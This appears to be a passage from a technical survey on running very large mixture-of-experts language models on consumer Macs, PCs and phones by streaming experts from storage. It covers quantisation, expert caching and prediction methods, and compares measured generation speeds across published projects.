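Storing the weights at 4 bits changes Qwen3.5-397B very little. The download page *Qwen3.5 397B A17B GGUF* compares versions by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity rises 0.7%, from 3.485 at 16 bits to 3.510 at 4.2 bits. In Chen and Yao's tests on Wikipedia text, using eight experts instead of ten raised it by 1.1%. The two measurements used different texts, so the comparison is rough, but Woods's much deeper cut in experts probably changes the model more than 4-bit storage does.

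With four experts per layer, the model uses about 12.5 billion weights per token instead of 17 billion. Unlike a pruned model, it still has access to all 397 billion, since the router can choose any expert. It is fairest to call this a reduced version of Qwen3.5-397B. Test scores and speeds measured on one version do not apply to the other.

The reduction is a setting, though, and the published file still contains everything needed to run ten experts, so anyone can run the full model at roughly half the speed. Li's program runs all the experts that the router selects, which shows that streaming can work without the reduction.

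### The 2-bit version and broken tool calls

Woods's first published version stored the experts at 2 bits. Each expert took up about 3.9 million bytes, somewhat more than half of the 7.1 million it takes at 4 bits, because the scales did not shrink. That version ran about a third faster than the current 4-bit one.

The project's paper called the 2-bit output "indistinguishable from 4-bit" in its tests. In use, however, the 2-bit model often wrote \name\ instead of "name" in JSON, a strict text format that models use to call tools. A person would hardly notice the error, but a program that expects valid JSON rejects the whole call. Woods then made the 4-bit version standard, and the README describes its tool calling as fully working.

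A Hacker News user called tarruda ran a version of Qwen3.5-397B at about 2.5 bits per weight on a Mac with an M1 Ultra chip and reported 87.9% on MMLU and 82.3% on GPQA. These scores are evidence against the general claim, made by some users in the same thread, that 2-bit models are useless for real work. tarruda's version fits in 128 GB of memory and generated about 20 tokens per second, more than four times as fast as Flash-MoE.

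The conversion method may explain much of the difference. Woods's script made the 2-bit experts by rounding the 4-bit ones again, so it started from weights that had already lost some accuracy. The program also used fewer experts, and nobody has published a test that separates the two causes.

### A program written mostly by an AI agent

Woods gave Apple's paper to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and had it improve the program through repeated experiments. According to Willison, the agent ran 90 experiments, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of the accompanying paper. Macinchem reports that Claude Code wrote all the code, and according to the README, the work took 24 hours. The program's main file has about 7,000 lines. Another 1,200 lines are instructions for Apple's GPUs, which require a specialised kind of programming that few people know well.

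Many of the experiments failed. Compressing the experts further made the program 13% slower, because unpacking them took more time than the smaller reads saved. Memory mapping made reading the expert files five times slower when they were not already in memory. An agent can try and discard such ideas quickly, since a speed test takes only seconds. Quality tests take much longer. Generating 200-token answers to 500 maths problems would take more than six hours at 4.36 tok/s, which may be one reason the project's quality tests were so limited.

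The research note *Flash-MoE* (2026) describes Woods as vice-president of AI platforms at CVS Health, an American health-care company, and a former chief technology officer of Joe Biden's 2020 presidential campaign. The project therefore shows that an experienced engineer no longer needs weeks of specialised programming to build such a system. It is weaker evidence of what someone without that background could do, because Woods chose the method and the paper to start from.

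Running the finished program takes much less skill than writing it. The user types commands to download the model, run the conversion scripts and compile the code with Apple's free developer tools. Others quickly built on the idea. Six days after his first post, Willison (2026) reported that one developer had run Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights, on a MacBook Pro with 96 GB of memory, and that another had run Qwen3.5-397B on an iPhone. By October, Li had also used AI tools for the code, experiments and writing of DeepInfer-Mac, a single-author paper.

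## Reducing the wait for the drive: caching, prediction and variable precision

The router cannot choose a layer's experts until the previous layer has finished, so the drive starts reading late in every layer. Programmers have tried to shorten the wait by keeping in memory the experts likely to be needed, predicting which ones to read, and reading some at lower precision.

### Why reads start late

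Eliseev and Mazur (2023), in *Fast Inference of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models with Offloading*, pointed out that a program can load the next layer of a dense model during computation but cannot do so with an MoE model. As a result, the drive is idle while the processor works on attention, and the processor soon has to wait for the drive to finish reading.

Lin and colleagues tested EDGE0, the program that adds a trained adapter to a 4-bit 35B model, on a MacBook with 16 GB of memory. A version without prediction spent most of its time waiting for experts. Yet the transfers themselves took at most 12% of the time per token, and the GPU was busy for only 35 to 41% of it. Most of the delay came from many short waits, one after another.

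### Early systems

Eliseev and Mazur ran Mixtral-8x7B, which has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token, on graphics cards too small to hold it. They kept most experts in main memory and gave each layer a small cache of recently used ones on the card. The program also predicted which experts the next layer would need by running that layer's router early. Each layer only adds to the data passing through the model, so the router's input changes little from one layer to the next, and the prediction is often right.

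The table shows what each step contributed with experts stored at about 2 bits. The T4 is an older data-centre GPU.

| Version | RTX 3060, 12 GB | T4, 16 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Load every expert in each layer | 0.92 tok/s | 0.66 tok/s |
| Load only the selected experts | 1.55 tok/s | 1.17 tok/s |
| Add the cache | 2.05 tok/s | 1.57 tok/s |
| Add guessing | 2.28 tok/s | 2.09 tok/s |

The cache made both machines about a third faster. Guessing added another third on the T4 but only 11% on the RTX 3060.

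Xue, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MoE-Infinity*, recorded which experts a model used for earlier text and used these records to decide which experts to load and which to drop. They cut the time per token by a factor of 3.1 to 16.7 compared with general-purpose programs such as vLLM and Ollama. *A Survey on Inference Optimization Techniques for Mixture of Experts Models* (2024) reports that the factor was only 1.96 on Mixtral compared with Eliseev and Mazur's program, which was already built for MoE models.

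*Pre-gated MoE* (2023) changed the model so that the router in each layer chooses the experts for the next layer. Reads can then start a layer early without guessing. The paper reports no loss of quality, but the method works only on models trained for it.

### Which experts to keep

Once the expert cache is full, the program must drop an expert for each new one it loads. Most programs drop the expert that has gone unused the longest (the recency rule) or the one with the fewest uses (the frequency rule). The ideal choice is the expert whose next use is furthest in the future. A program can't know which expert that is while it is running, but researchers can work it out afterwards from a recording of which experts were used and compare other rules against it.

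Shams (2026) compared these rules in *Paging the Experts*, using recordings from an iPhone 17 Pro Max running Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The table shows the hit rate for three cache sizes.

| Expert to drop | Room for 303 experts | Room for 341 | Room for 606 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused the longest | 0% | 38.6% | 47.6% |
| Fewest uses | 0% | 1.8% | 7.8% |
| Chosen at random | 18.8% | 21.8% | 37.5% |
| Next use furthest away | 54.5% | 56.9% | 68.2% |

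The recency rule's hit rate was zero because of the model's layout. Each of the 40 layers uses eight experts per token. Before the program returns to a given layer for the next token, the other 39 layers use 312 experts, so a cache with room for 303 has always dropped the experts that layer used last time. Dropping experts at random works better. The frequency rule did badly at every size, partly because Shams's version discarded an expert's count whenever it dropped the expert.

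A better hit rate saved less time than these figures suggest. On the phone, caching 341 experts instead of 303 under the recency rule cut the data read by 38 to 40%. Total time fell by 8 to 16% in four of the five valid comparisons and rose by 7% in the other.

Eliseev and Mazur gave each layer a fixed share of the cache, which stops layers from pushing out each other's experts. But some layers need more room than others. *Who Should Own the Expert Cache?* (2026) cites a proof that, in the worst case, fixed shares can perform arbitrarily worse than the ideal.

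#### Learning what to drop

Researchers disagree about whether a cache should keep the most recently used experts or the most frequently used ones. *In-depth Analysis on Caching and Pre-fetching in Mixture of Experts Offloading* (2025) found that models use some experts far more than others, and suggested that a frequency rule might therefore be faster. *FlashMoE* (2026) compared the two rules on Qwen3-30B-A3B and found that recency made the better choice about 56% of the time. Because the split is nearly even, a combination of the two rules should do better than either alone.

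FlashMoE trains a small neural network to make the choice. For each cached expert, the network receives two numbers:

recency = 1 ÷ steps since the last use

frequency = uses of this expert ÷ uses of the most-used expert

The network learns from recordings in which the ideal choice is known. It then scores the experts, and the program drops the one with the highest score. Preparing the network for a small model took about two hours, including 20 minutes on a data-centre GPU. Running it adds almost no delay, because it takes about 0.16 milliseconds and can run during the 3 milliseconds it takes to load an expert.

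The test machine was a desktop with a 16 GB RTX 5070 Ti graphics card and a 7.4 GB/s drive. The researchers blocked off all but about 1 GB of its main memory to imitate a smaller machine. In one comparison, the hit rate was 86% with the ideal choice and 73% with the recency rule, so the recency rule led to nearly twice as many reads. Of the experts that the recency rule dropped, 34% were needed again within five steps.

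FlashMoE's best-known results, a hit rate up to 51% higher and a speed up to 2.6 times as high, both depend on weak comparisons. The 51% gain is over the frequency rule on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small model, and the gain over the recency rule was 21%. Together with the reported savings in reads, these figures imply hit rates of about 62% for FlashMoE, 51% for recency and 41% for frequency. The 2.6 times figure compares FlashMoE with other complete programs, some of which were designed to keep the whole model in main memory but had almost no memory available. With everything else the same, replacing the recency rule with the trained network raised speed by 22% on OLMoE and 7% on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

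Even these gains may not carry over to other uses. The training recordings and the test questions came from the same collection of trivia questions, and a conversation about programming might use the experts in a different pattern. *SpecMD*, an Apple study by Hoang, Jaiswal and colleagues, said that the way caching rules interact with each other and with different hardware was still poorly understood.

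### Reading experts before the router chooses them

A program can also predict which experts a layer will use and start reading them early. A wrong prediction only wastes some of the drive's time, because the program then reads the correct experts as usual.

Prediction works less well alongside a good cache. *Accelerating Offloading-Based MoE Inference by Interleaving Concurrent Requests* (2026) tested three programs with different prediction methods and found that much of what they fetched went unused in the layer it was meant for. This is probably because the easiest experts to predict are those the model keeps reusing, which the cache already holds, so the remaining reads are for the experts that are hardest to predict.

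Shams's tests on the iPhone model show the same problem. The program predicted that the top-weighted expert for one token would be used again in the same layer for the next token, which was right 61% of the time. In a live test with room for 341 experts, it made 1,491 predictions per run, but every predicted expert was already in memory. It also lost 74 cache hits, because checking for an expert counted as using it and changed which ones the cache dropped. In a test on a Mac with room for 303 experts, the program made 10,334 early reads, of which 6,223 were useful, but the total data read rose by 1.3%.

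Prediction is more useful when little is cached. *SpecPrefetch* (2026) tested prediction on a Snapdragon 8 Elite, a phone processor, after emptying the cache. Reading weights early saved more time than making the predictions took.

### EDGE0: the prediction becomes the choice

EDGE0 avoids wrong predictions by using the predicted experts even when the original router would have picked others. It runs Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose weights take up 19.5 GB at 4 bits. A small network attached to each layer predicts which experts the next layer will use for the next token, and the program uses those experts when that token arrives. It chooses experts this way in 32 of the 40 layers.

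Lin and colleagues also tried predicting one layer ahead, as in Pre-gated MoE. In their program, this made the GPU stop and wait in every layer, which added 30 to 100 milliseconds per token, more than the early reads could save. Predicting a whole token ahead leaves much more time for reading but is less accurate, because the program has to choose experts for a token it hasn't generated yet.

#### Retraining the model

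The model needs extra training to cope with experts that its router did not choose. Lin and colleagues did this in three stages:

1. They trained the small networks to imitate the original routers.
2. They trained the adapter on about two million samples of text from the original model, with predicted experts in use.
3. They had the new model write its own text and trained it to match the original's probabilities for that text, using about 200,000 samples.

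After the first stage alone, the model produced repetitive, broken text. The adapter adds only 42 MB, and the 4-bit weights themselves stay unchanged.

The finished version scored 3.9 points lower on average than the original at 16 bits.

| Test | Original, 16 bits | EDGE0 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition maths) | 92.7 | 86.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 95.1 | 90.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 81.8 | 79.8 |
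| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 84.6 | 81.0 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 61.7 | 57.9 |

The loss combines the effects of 4-bit weights, predicted experts and using four experts per token instead of eight. The paper does not measure these effects separately. As with other quantised models, the largest loss was on problems that need long chains of reasoning.

#### Why prediction helped one Mac and not another

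On a Mac mini with 24 GB of memory, EDGE0 generated 20.4 tokens per second with a peak of 2.9 GiB of active memory. An ordinary program that kept all the weights in memory used 18.2 GiB and generated 3.9 tokens per second.

Prediction contributed almost nothing to this fivefold difference, since EDGE0 still generated 19.9 tok/s with prediction switched off. The ordinary program was slow because it left too little memory for the operating system and the KV cache, so the Mac had to keep moving data to and from the drive. It also used eight experts per token instead of four.

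EDGE0 leaves caching to the operating system, as Woods's Flash-MoE does. The Mac mini probably had enough free memory to cache most of the expert file, which would have left little waiting to remove. At 20.4 tok/s, each token takes 49 milliseconds, and Lin and colleagues estimate that preparing the GPU's work takes 44 milliseconds however fast the storage is.

The 16 GB MacBook, which has an older M2 chip, could not cache the whole file, and there prediction nearly doubled the speed.

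| Experts per token | Without prediction | With prediction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8 tok/s | 8.6 tok/s | 80% |
| 4 | 3.5 tok/s | 6.4 tok/s | 82% |
| 8 | 1.8 tok/s | 3.3 tok/s | 84% |

With four experts, prediction cut the program's waiting time from 244 to 102 milliseconds per token, although the program read 16% more data. Prediction therefore starts reads earlier but does not avoid them. Using four experts instead of eight helped about as much, raising the speed with prediction from 3.3 to 6.4 tokens per second.

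The method suits a machine whose memory is slightly too small for the model. It requires retraining each new model, whereas a simple caching rule, such as keeping the most recently used weights in memory, works on any model immediately.

### PagedMoE: reading only as many bits as needed

A program can also reduce the wait by reading less data for the experts that matter least. The survey of MoE methods describes an early example, HOBBIT, which loads less important experts at low precision when they are missing from the cache. Lin and colleagues at Tsinghua University, a different team from EDGE0's, built PagedMoE, which can vary each expert's precision between 1 and 8 bits from token to token.

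#### Choosing the precision

A layer multiplies each expert's output by its router weight, so rounding errors in an expert with a small weight have little effect. PagedMoE estimates the total error in a layer as

estimated error = sum of (router weight)² × (expert's squared rounding error)

The rounding errors are measured once for each expert at each precision. If two experts have similar rounding errors but weights of 0.3 and 0.1, an extra bit reduces the estimated error nine times as much for the first as for the second.

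Qwen3.5-397B uses ten experts per layer, so an average of 2.5 bits per weight gives the program 25 bits to distribute among them. The program first gives every expert one bit per weight, then assigns the other 15 one at a time, each to the expert where it most reduces the estimated error. Compared with uniform precision, this lowered the error in a layer's output from 55% to 37% at an average of 2 bits, and from 15% to 10% at 4 bits.

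#### Why separate copies spoil the cache

Storing a separate copy of each expert at each precision, the obvious way to vary precision, lowers the cache hit rate. Suppose one token needs an expert at 2 bits and the next needs the same expert at 4. The 2-bit copy in memory shares no data with the 4-bit copy, so the program has to read the whole 4-bit copy from the drive. With a 24 GiB cache, the hit rate was 57% when every expert was at 4 bits and 35% with separate copies averaging 4 bits. A full set of copies from 1 to 8 bits would also take nine times as much drive space as a single 4-bit copy.

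PagedMoE stores each expert once, in a form whose first bits are a usable coarse version. Suppose two bits can represent four values:

| Stored bits | Value from both bits | Value from the first bit only |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| 01 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 11 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The first bit of a weight alone gives the average of the two values it could stand for, and the second bit makes the weight more precise. The file stores the first bits of all the expert's weights together, then all the second bits, and so on up to the eighth. To go from 2 bits per weight to 4, the program reads only the third and fourth sets. When memory runs short, it drops an expert's last sets first, which leaves a less precise version that still works.

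The method needs more room on the drive. At 8 bits per weight, the experts of Qwen3.5-397B take up about 390 GB, nearly twice as much as at 4 bits.

#### How much faster it runs

The test machine was a powerful desktop with a 16-core AMD Ryzen 9 9950X processor, an RTX 5090 graphics card, 64 GB of main memory and a fast PCIe 5.0 drive. The GPU ran the parts of the model that every token uses, and the CPU computed the experts. Unlike Flash-MoE, PagedMoE used all ten experts per layer. The table gives the speeds with a 24 GiB expert cache.

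| Version | Qwen3.5-397B | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Every expert at 4 bits | 5.71 tok/s | 1.58 tok/s |
| Average of 2.5 bits, separate copies | 6.67 tok/s | 2.12 tok/s |
| Average of 2.5 bits, one shared copy | 8.89 tok/s | 2.64 tok/s |

For Qwen3.5-397B, the shared copy raised the hit rate, measured by the amount of data, from 48% to 69% and cut reading from 1.14 to 0.69 GiB per token. Reading fewer bits raised the speed from 5.71 to 6.67 tok/s. Sharing accounted for the rest of the gain, so the storage format increased speed more than the lower precision did.

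PagedMoE's own cache also made it much faster. PagedMoE reached 8.89 tok/s using about 29 GiB of memory in total, while a version with the same files and precision that used memory mapping instead reached 3.61 tok/s with 32 GiB. This is consistent with Woods's finding that Flash-MoE ran faster without its own cache, because his program still requested whole experts, while memory mapping loads pages only when the calculation reaches them.

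The loss of quality looks small. At 2.5 bits, Qwen3.5-397B scored 96.9% on primary-school maths problems and 52.5% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 97.5% and 54.6% at 16 bits. Its perplexity rose by 2.2%. The GPQA scores are low for this model, probably because the test limited how long it could reason. The paper has no results for competition maths or tool calls, where other models have lost the most quality at low precision.

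### CCAMoE: drafting with cached experts

*CCAMoE* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) drafts a few tokens at a time using only the experts already in graphics memory, so drafting never has to wait for missing ones. The full model then checks all the drafted tokens in a single pass, much as it would process a prompt. The program keeps the tokens before the first one the full model rejects, then adds one token from the full model. This technique, called speculative decoding, normally requires a second, smaller model to write the draft, and that model takes up memory that could hold experts.

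The draft is surprisingly good even when most experts are missing. In a preliminary test with 31% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts in the cache, the full model accepted an average of 4.75 out of every 8 drafted tokens. With 12.5% cached, it accepted 2.28. The system can also load missing experts while it drafts, because the router still identifies the ones it would have used. In a test with four-token drafts, this raised the average number of accepted tokens from 2.06 to 3.23 and halved the time for each check.

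On an RTX 4090 with 24 GB of graphics memory, CCAMoE ran the model at 16 bits and generated 46 tokens per second. It was 1.78 to 2.33 times as fast as the best competing program in each test. On an RTX 3080 with 10 GB, the gain on two models was 20 to 34%.

CCAMoE keeps the missing experts in main memory, where the CPU can compute them directly, and nobody has yet shown similar gains with experts on a drive. Checking drafted tokens requires reading the experts for all of them, including any that are rejected. To check four drafted tokens, the model processes five tokens together. If GLM-5.2's router picked experts at random, these five would need about 38 different experts per layer. If all four drafted tokens were accepted, the model would produce five tokens and read about 7.5 experts per layer for each, slightly fewer than the usual eight. If only two were accepted, it would produce three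 tokens and read about 12.5 experts per layer for each, more than without drafting. Real tokens share more experts than this, so the drive would have less to read.

### Which methods change the output

Caching rules and ordinary early reads do not change the model's output, because every token still uses the experts its router selected, at the same precision. Shams tested this by running the same program with small and large caches. In one set of tests, all 640 tokens matched, even though the small cache had dropped experts 183,699 times. Another 2,560 comparisons, some with early reads, also matched.

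Running a model in a different program can change its output even when the weights and the method of choosing experts are the same. For all five of Shams's prompts, a Mac running a different program produced different text from the phone, and in three cases the difference appeared within the first three tokens. Tiny differences in arithmetic were enough to change which of two likely words the model produced.

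The full model checks and corrects CCAMoE's approximate drafts, so each possible output is as likely as it would be without drafting, although a particular answer may be worded differently.

EDGE0 and PagedMoE both change the model's calculations. EDGE0 replaces most of the router's choices, and PagedMoE changes the precision of the experts. PagedMoE sets the precision regardless of what is in memory, so its cache affects only the speed.

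Cache-aware routing changes the output in a less predictable way. Skliar, van Rozendaal and colleagues proposed it for phones in *Mixture of Cache-Conditional Experts for Efficient Mobile Device Inference* (2024). The program favours experts already in memory over ones the router scored slightly higher. Zhang and colleagues note that the effects last, because later tokens build on the altered text and KV cache, and that errors can accumulate in long answers. The output also depends on what the cache contains, so the same question could get a different answer after a different conversation.

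## Measured speeds on phones, laptops and desktops

Published speeds for home machines differ by a factor of more than 10,000. In one test, GLM-5.2 initially took about half a minute per token when streaming from a drive, while colibrì has run OLMoE, a 7B model, at 355 tokens per second on a graphics card. Most of the difference comes from model size and whether the weights fit in memory.

### colibrì

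The developer vforno wrote colibrì to run GLM-5.2 on a 12-core laptop with 25 GB of memory. In the *Show HN* post introducing it, vforno described wanting the model to work "at all costs, even slowly". The first version was one file of about 1,300 lines. The program now runs more than a dozen large and small models, and many of its published speeds come from users' machines.

colibrì places weights according to how often the model needs them. Once the weights that every token uses are in memory, the most-used experts get whatever fast memory is left, on a graphics card or in main memory. The program also records which experts a user's conversations need and loads the favourites in advance, so it becomes faster with use. By default, placement affects only the speed.

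colibrì's developers list these results for GLM-5.2 at 4 bits. The original laptop wrote 0.05 to 0.1 tok/s with a cold cache. At 11 GB of experts per token, that is only about 0.6 to 1.1 GB/s, far less than a good drive delivers. A machine with an RTX 5070 Ti graphics card reached 1.07 tok/s, and a desktop with a Ryzen AI Max+ 395 processor and 128 GB of memory reached 1.83 after warming up.

The fastest result, 9.0 to 9.2 tok/s, came from a machine with six RTX 5090 cards. The machine did not need to read from the drive while generating text. The cards have 192 GB of memory in total, less than half the size of the model, so main memory must have held the rest.

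Heavier compression helps a machine with moderate memory. One of the project's test desktops has 62 GB of main memory, a 24 GB graphics card and two drives. It ran GLM-5.2 at about 2.2 bits per weight and reached 0.65 tok/s. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which nearly fits in the machine's combined memory when compressed to 83 GB, ran at 6.1 to 6.5 tok/s, about four times as fast as the 4-bit version on a PC with less memory.

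The installer estimates how fast each model would run on the user's machine and recommends the most capable one that should reach 20 tok/s. It halves the estimate for streamed models, so for most users it will recommend a small model that fits in memory.

Independent tests have given lower speeds. In a Reddit user's test summarised by Tabbit, GLM-5.2 started at about 0.03 tokens per second on a machine with 132 GB of memory and no graphics card. It reached 0.22 tokens per second after several prompts, as the hit rate rose from 21% to 71%.

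Sleeping Robots used the same processor and amount of memory as the 1.83 tok/s run but got only 0.30 tok/s with all the experts in use. A slow drive explains part of the gap. Sleeping Robots also erased colibrì's record of past use before each new group of settings and did only one warm run per setting, so the program had little chance to learn which experts to keep.

Another streaming program, ds4, gives a similar speed with much less memory. *GLM 5.2 ds4 gguf* reports about 0.4 tok/s on a PC with a 16 GB graphics card and 30 GB of main memory.

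### Kimi K3 and other streamed models

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token, according to SGLang. Running the model, colibrì takes about 9.4 seconds to generate each token, reading experts at 6.3 GB/s.

WASTE, since renamed WARP, is several times faster. The company SQLite Cloud built it mainly to run this model. It stores the experts at 3 bits, which reduces the file to 982 GB and the experts needed for one token to about 17 GB. In *The WASTE inference engine*, Bambini reported 0.32 tok/s on a MacBook Pro with an M5 Pro chip and 64 GB of memory. WARP's developers now list 0.45 to 0.62 tok/s on the same machine.

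The drive explains only part of WARP's lead. WASTE's developers estimated on Moonshot AI's download page for Kimi K3 that 4-bit experts would require reading about 23 GB per token. At 6.3 GB/s, that takes less than 4 seconds, so more than half of colibrì's 9.4 seconds must have gone to other work.

Before K3's weights came out, WASTE's developers projected 1 to 1.5 tok/s from tests on a smaller model, but this projection was wrong. Bambini attributes the error to the large share of K3 that must stay in memory, the smaller cache this leaves, and the time spent on calculation.

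A larger cache can also slow generation. Increasing WARP's expert cache from 3.3 to 17.3 GB raised the speed by about 10%, to 0.63 tok/s. At 23.3 GB, the speed fell to 0.07–0.09 tok/s even though the hit rate kept rising. The Mac had run short of memory, so WARP often had to wait for the operating system to bring back a "cached" expert.

A third program, slotstream, streams Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on Macs. The model has a 51B lookup table in addition to 125B weights, of which it uses 6B per token. The program's maintainer, carloslfu, hosts a copy of the model, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next MLX 4-bit (mirror)*, and slotstream checks each downloaded file against a built-in fingerprint. carloslfu lists no speeds there, but other developers have timed the model both streamed and in memory.

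colibrì streamed it at 1.9 to 2.6 tok/s on a desktop with about 64 GB of memory, or 4.0 with the experts at 4 bits. With the model in memory, Sleeping Robots' *Running Qwen 3.8 Flash Next on Strix Halo* reports 15 to 20 tok/s on a 128 GB desktop, and *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next MLX 4-bit* reports 25 to 35 on Macs. The Mac figure includes a gain from drafting several tokens at a time.

Willison collected some of the most extreme runs. One developer ran the trillion-weight Kimi K2.5 on a MacBook Pro with 96 GB of memory, and another later reached about 1.7 tok/s on an M4 Max machine with 128 GB. Qwen3.5-397B ran at 0.6 tok/s on an iPhone, about a seventh of the speed of Woods's Flash-MoE on a laptop.

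### Models that fit in memory

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B ran on home computers without streaming. It generated 6.0 tok/s on the processor of an eight-core Ryzen desktop and 9.9 tok/s when it also used the graphics unit built into the same chip. On the test desktop with the 24 GB graphics card, it generated 93 to 105 tok/s.

Part of this gap comes from the test conditions. colibrì's developers cleared the model's files from memory before the runs on the Ryzen desktop, so the program had to load experts from the drive again. The other desktop generated 13.9 tok/s on its processor alone, in a test that did not start by clearing the files from memory. A thin laptop with an Intel i7-1355U reached only 2.1 tok/s.

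Very large models also run much faster when a machine can hold them in memory. oMLX's *GLM-5-4bit_副本* lists 17.1 tok/s for GLM-5 on a Mac with 512 GB of unified memory. Daily News' *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second* reports 4 tok/s for a 2-bit Kimi K3 on a machine with 768 GB of main memory and two RTX 5090 cards, about seven times WARP's speed.

Software can matter as much as hardware. *GLM-5.2 IQ4_XS on 4× GB10* reports 6.28 tok/s from four linked desktops with 128 GB each. *GLM-5.2 on a 4× GB10 cluster* reports about 22 tok/s on the same kind of machines, using different software and a model pruned by 15%. Most of the improvement from tuning came from drafting several tokens at once. But in Sleeping Robots' streaming test, drafting cut the best speed from 0.42 to 0.29 tok/s because checking the drafts required reading more experts from the drive.

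### Phones

Phones can generate text quickly with models of a few billion weights. Beebom's *I Tested On-Device AI on Android and iPhone* timed Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google, on three chips released in 2025. The model generated 51 tokens per second on Apple's A19 Pro, 49 on Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 and 16 on MediaTek's Dimensity 9500. Each run produced only 256 tokens, which took about five seconds on the iPhone.

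Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) compares the speed and ability of small models on an iPhone 17 Pro. Of 41 compressed models, 33 ran successfully. They took between 0.9 and 26.7 seconds to read a 1,024-token prompt and write 256 tokens. LFM2.5-2.6B took 8.0 seconds and 2.3 GB of memory. Nanbeige4.2-3B had the same average score for ability but took 21.4 seconds. The two 9B models took more than 25 seconds and 6.9 GB, which leaves limited room for other apps on a 12 GB phone.

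Liquid AI, which makes the LFM models, ran the speed tests in a climate-controlled facility, but Artificial Analysis checked Liquid AI's method and ran the ability tests itself.

Extreme compression lets phones run larger models. Notebookcheck describes a version of the dense Qwen3.6 27B that the company PrismML cut to 3.9 GB, or about 1.2 bits per weight. PrismML reports about 11 tok/s on an iPhone, which requires about 43 GB/s of memory bandwidth and is plausible for a recent phone.

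Streaming weights from storage is slower than keeping them in memory, but it lets the model be compressed less. Daily News' *Gemma 4 26B Model Run on iPhone 17 Pro via Model Paging* reports 3.5 tokens per second for a mixture-of-experts model whose experts stayed in the phone's storage.

Phones also slow down as they warm up. Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Inference at the Edge*, had a 1.5B model write the same essay 20 times in a row. An iPhone 16 Pro lost about 40% of its speed within three runs and settled at 23.7 tok/s. A Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra lost about 15% over the 20 runs and settled near 10 tok/s.

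### The main results side by side

The table lists total and active parameters and the approximate average number of bits per weight. A dash means the source does not give the figure.

| Model | Total / active | Bits | Machine | Memory | Tok/s | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Streamed from the drive* | | | | | | |
| GLM-5.2 | 744B / 40B | 4 | 12-core laptop | 25 GB | 0.05–0.1, cold | colibrì |
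| GLM-5.2 | 744B / 40B | 4 | PC without a graphics card | 132 GB | 0.03 cold, 0.22 warm | Tabbit |
| GLM-5.2 | 744B / 40B | 4 | Ryzen AI Max+ 395 desktop | 128 GB | 0.30, warm | Sleeping Robots |
| GLM-5.2 | 744B / 40B | 4 | Ryzen AI Max+ 395 machine | 128 GB | 1.83, warm | colibrì |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T / 104B | 4 | – | – | 0.11 | colibrì |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T / 104B | 3 | MacBook Pro, M5 Pro | 64 GB | 0.45–0.62 | WARP |
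| Kimi K2.5 | 1T / 32B | – | M4 Max machine | 128 GB | 1.7 | Willison |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397B / 17B | – | iPhone | – | 0.6 | Willison |
| *Held in memory* | | | | | | |
| GLM-5.2 | 744B / 40B | 4 | PC with six RTX 5090 cards | 192 GB graphics, plus main | 9.0–9.2 | colibrì |
| GLM-5 | 744B / 40B | 4 | Mac, M3 Ultra | 512 GB | 12.9–17.1 | oMLX |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T / 104B | 2 | PC with two RTX 5090 cards | 768 GB main | 4 | Daily News |
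| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35B / 3B | 5 | Ryzen desktop, processor only | about 64 GB | 6.0 | colibrì |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35B / 3B | 5 | PC with a 24 GB card | 62 GB main | 93–105 | colibrì |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27B, dense | 1.2 | iPhone | – | 11 | Notebookcheck |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.5B, dense | 4 | iPhone 16 Pro | 8 GB | 23.7, hot | Tummalapalli and colleagues |

### Why the figures are hard to compare

A cold cache can make the same program look several times slower, as in the Reddit user's sevenfold range. Short tests add to this problem because they end before the cache has fully adapted to the conversation. They also cannot show how heat or a long text affects the speed. WARP's developers illustrate its speed with a 16-token answer about the capital of Italy, and Sleeping Robots generated 24 tokens per run.

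A long prompt also slows writing, because it enlarges the KV cache. On the 512 GB Mac, GLM-5 slowed from 17.1 tok/s with a 1,000-token prompt to 12.9 tok/s with a 16,000-token prompt.

Some speeds depend on using fewer experts. Kimi K3 normally uses 16 in each layer. With eight, WARP's speed rose from 0.59 to 0.89 tok/s, and the model still produced the same text on the prompts WARP's developers tried. With four, it reached 1.06 tok/s but stopped following the prompt within a few tokens. The developers keep 16 as the default. Sleeping Robots' 0.42 tok/s also depended on skipping some experts.

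Most of the streamed results come from people timing their own software on machines they have tuned for it. The colibrì benchmarks on the desktop with the 24 GB card, for example, often give the better of two runs. Both projects publish failed experiments as well as successes, which makes deliberate exaggeration less likely, but a new user will probably get speeds closer to the independent results at first.

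### Waiting for the first word

With a very large streamed model, prefill alone can take many minutes. In the discussion on Moonshot AI's page, a user reviewing WASTE quotes a prompt speed of 0.47 tok/s for Kimi K3. At that rate, a 1,000-token prompt would take 35 minutes. Images are also slow, since WARP turns an 896 by 896 pixel image into 256 prompt positions, which take 12 minutes at 2.8 seconds each.

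Smaller or more compressed models start answering much sooner. On the colibrì desktop with the 24 GB card, a 2-bit version of the 321B model GLM-5.3-Flash processes about 17 prompt tokens per second, so the same prompt takes about a minute. Even with all the weights in memory, the 512 GB Mac took 137 seconds to start answering a 16,000-token prompt.

Later messages in a conversation don't repeat this wait if the program keeps the KV cache. colibrì can save the cache to the drive and reopen a conversation without reprocessing the text. This matters most for agents, which send a long history with every step. When colibrì began to preserve an agent's conversation during short side requests, one 14,810-token turn took 4.9 seconds instead of 86.

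### Heat and battery

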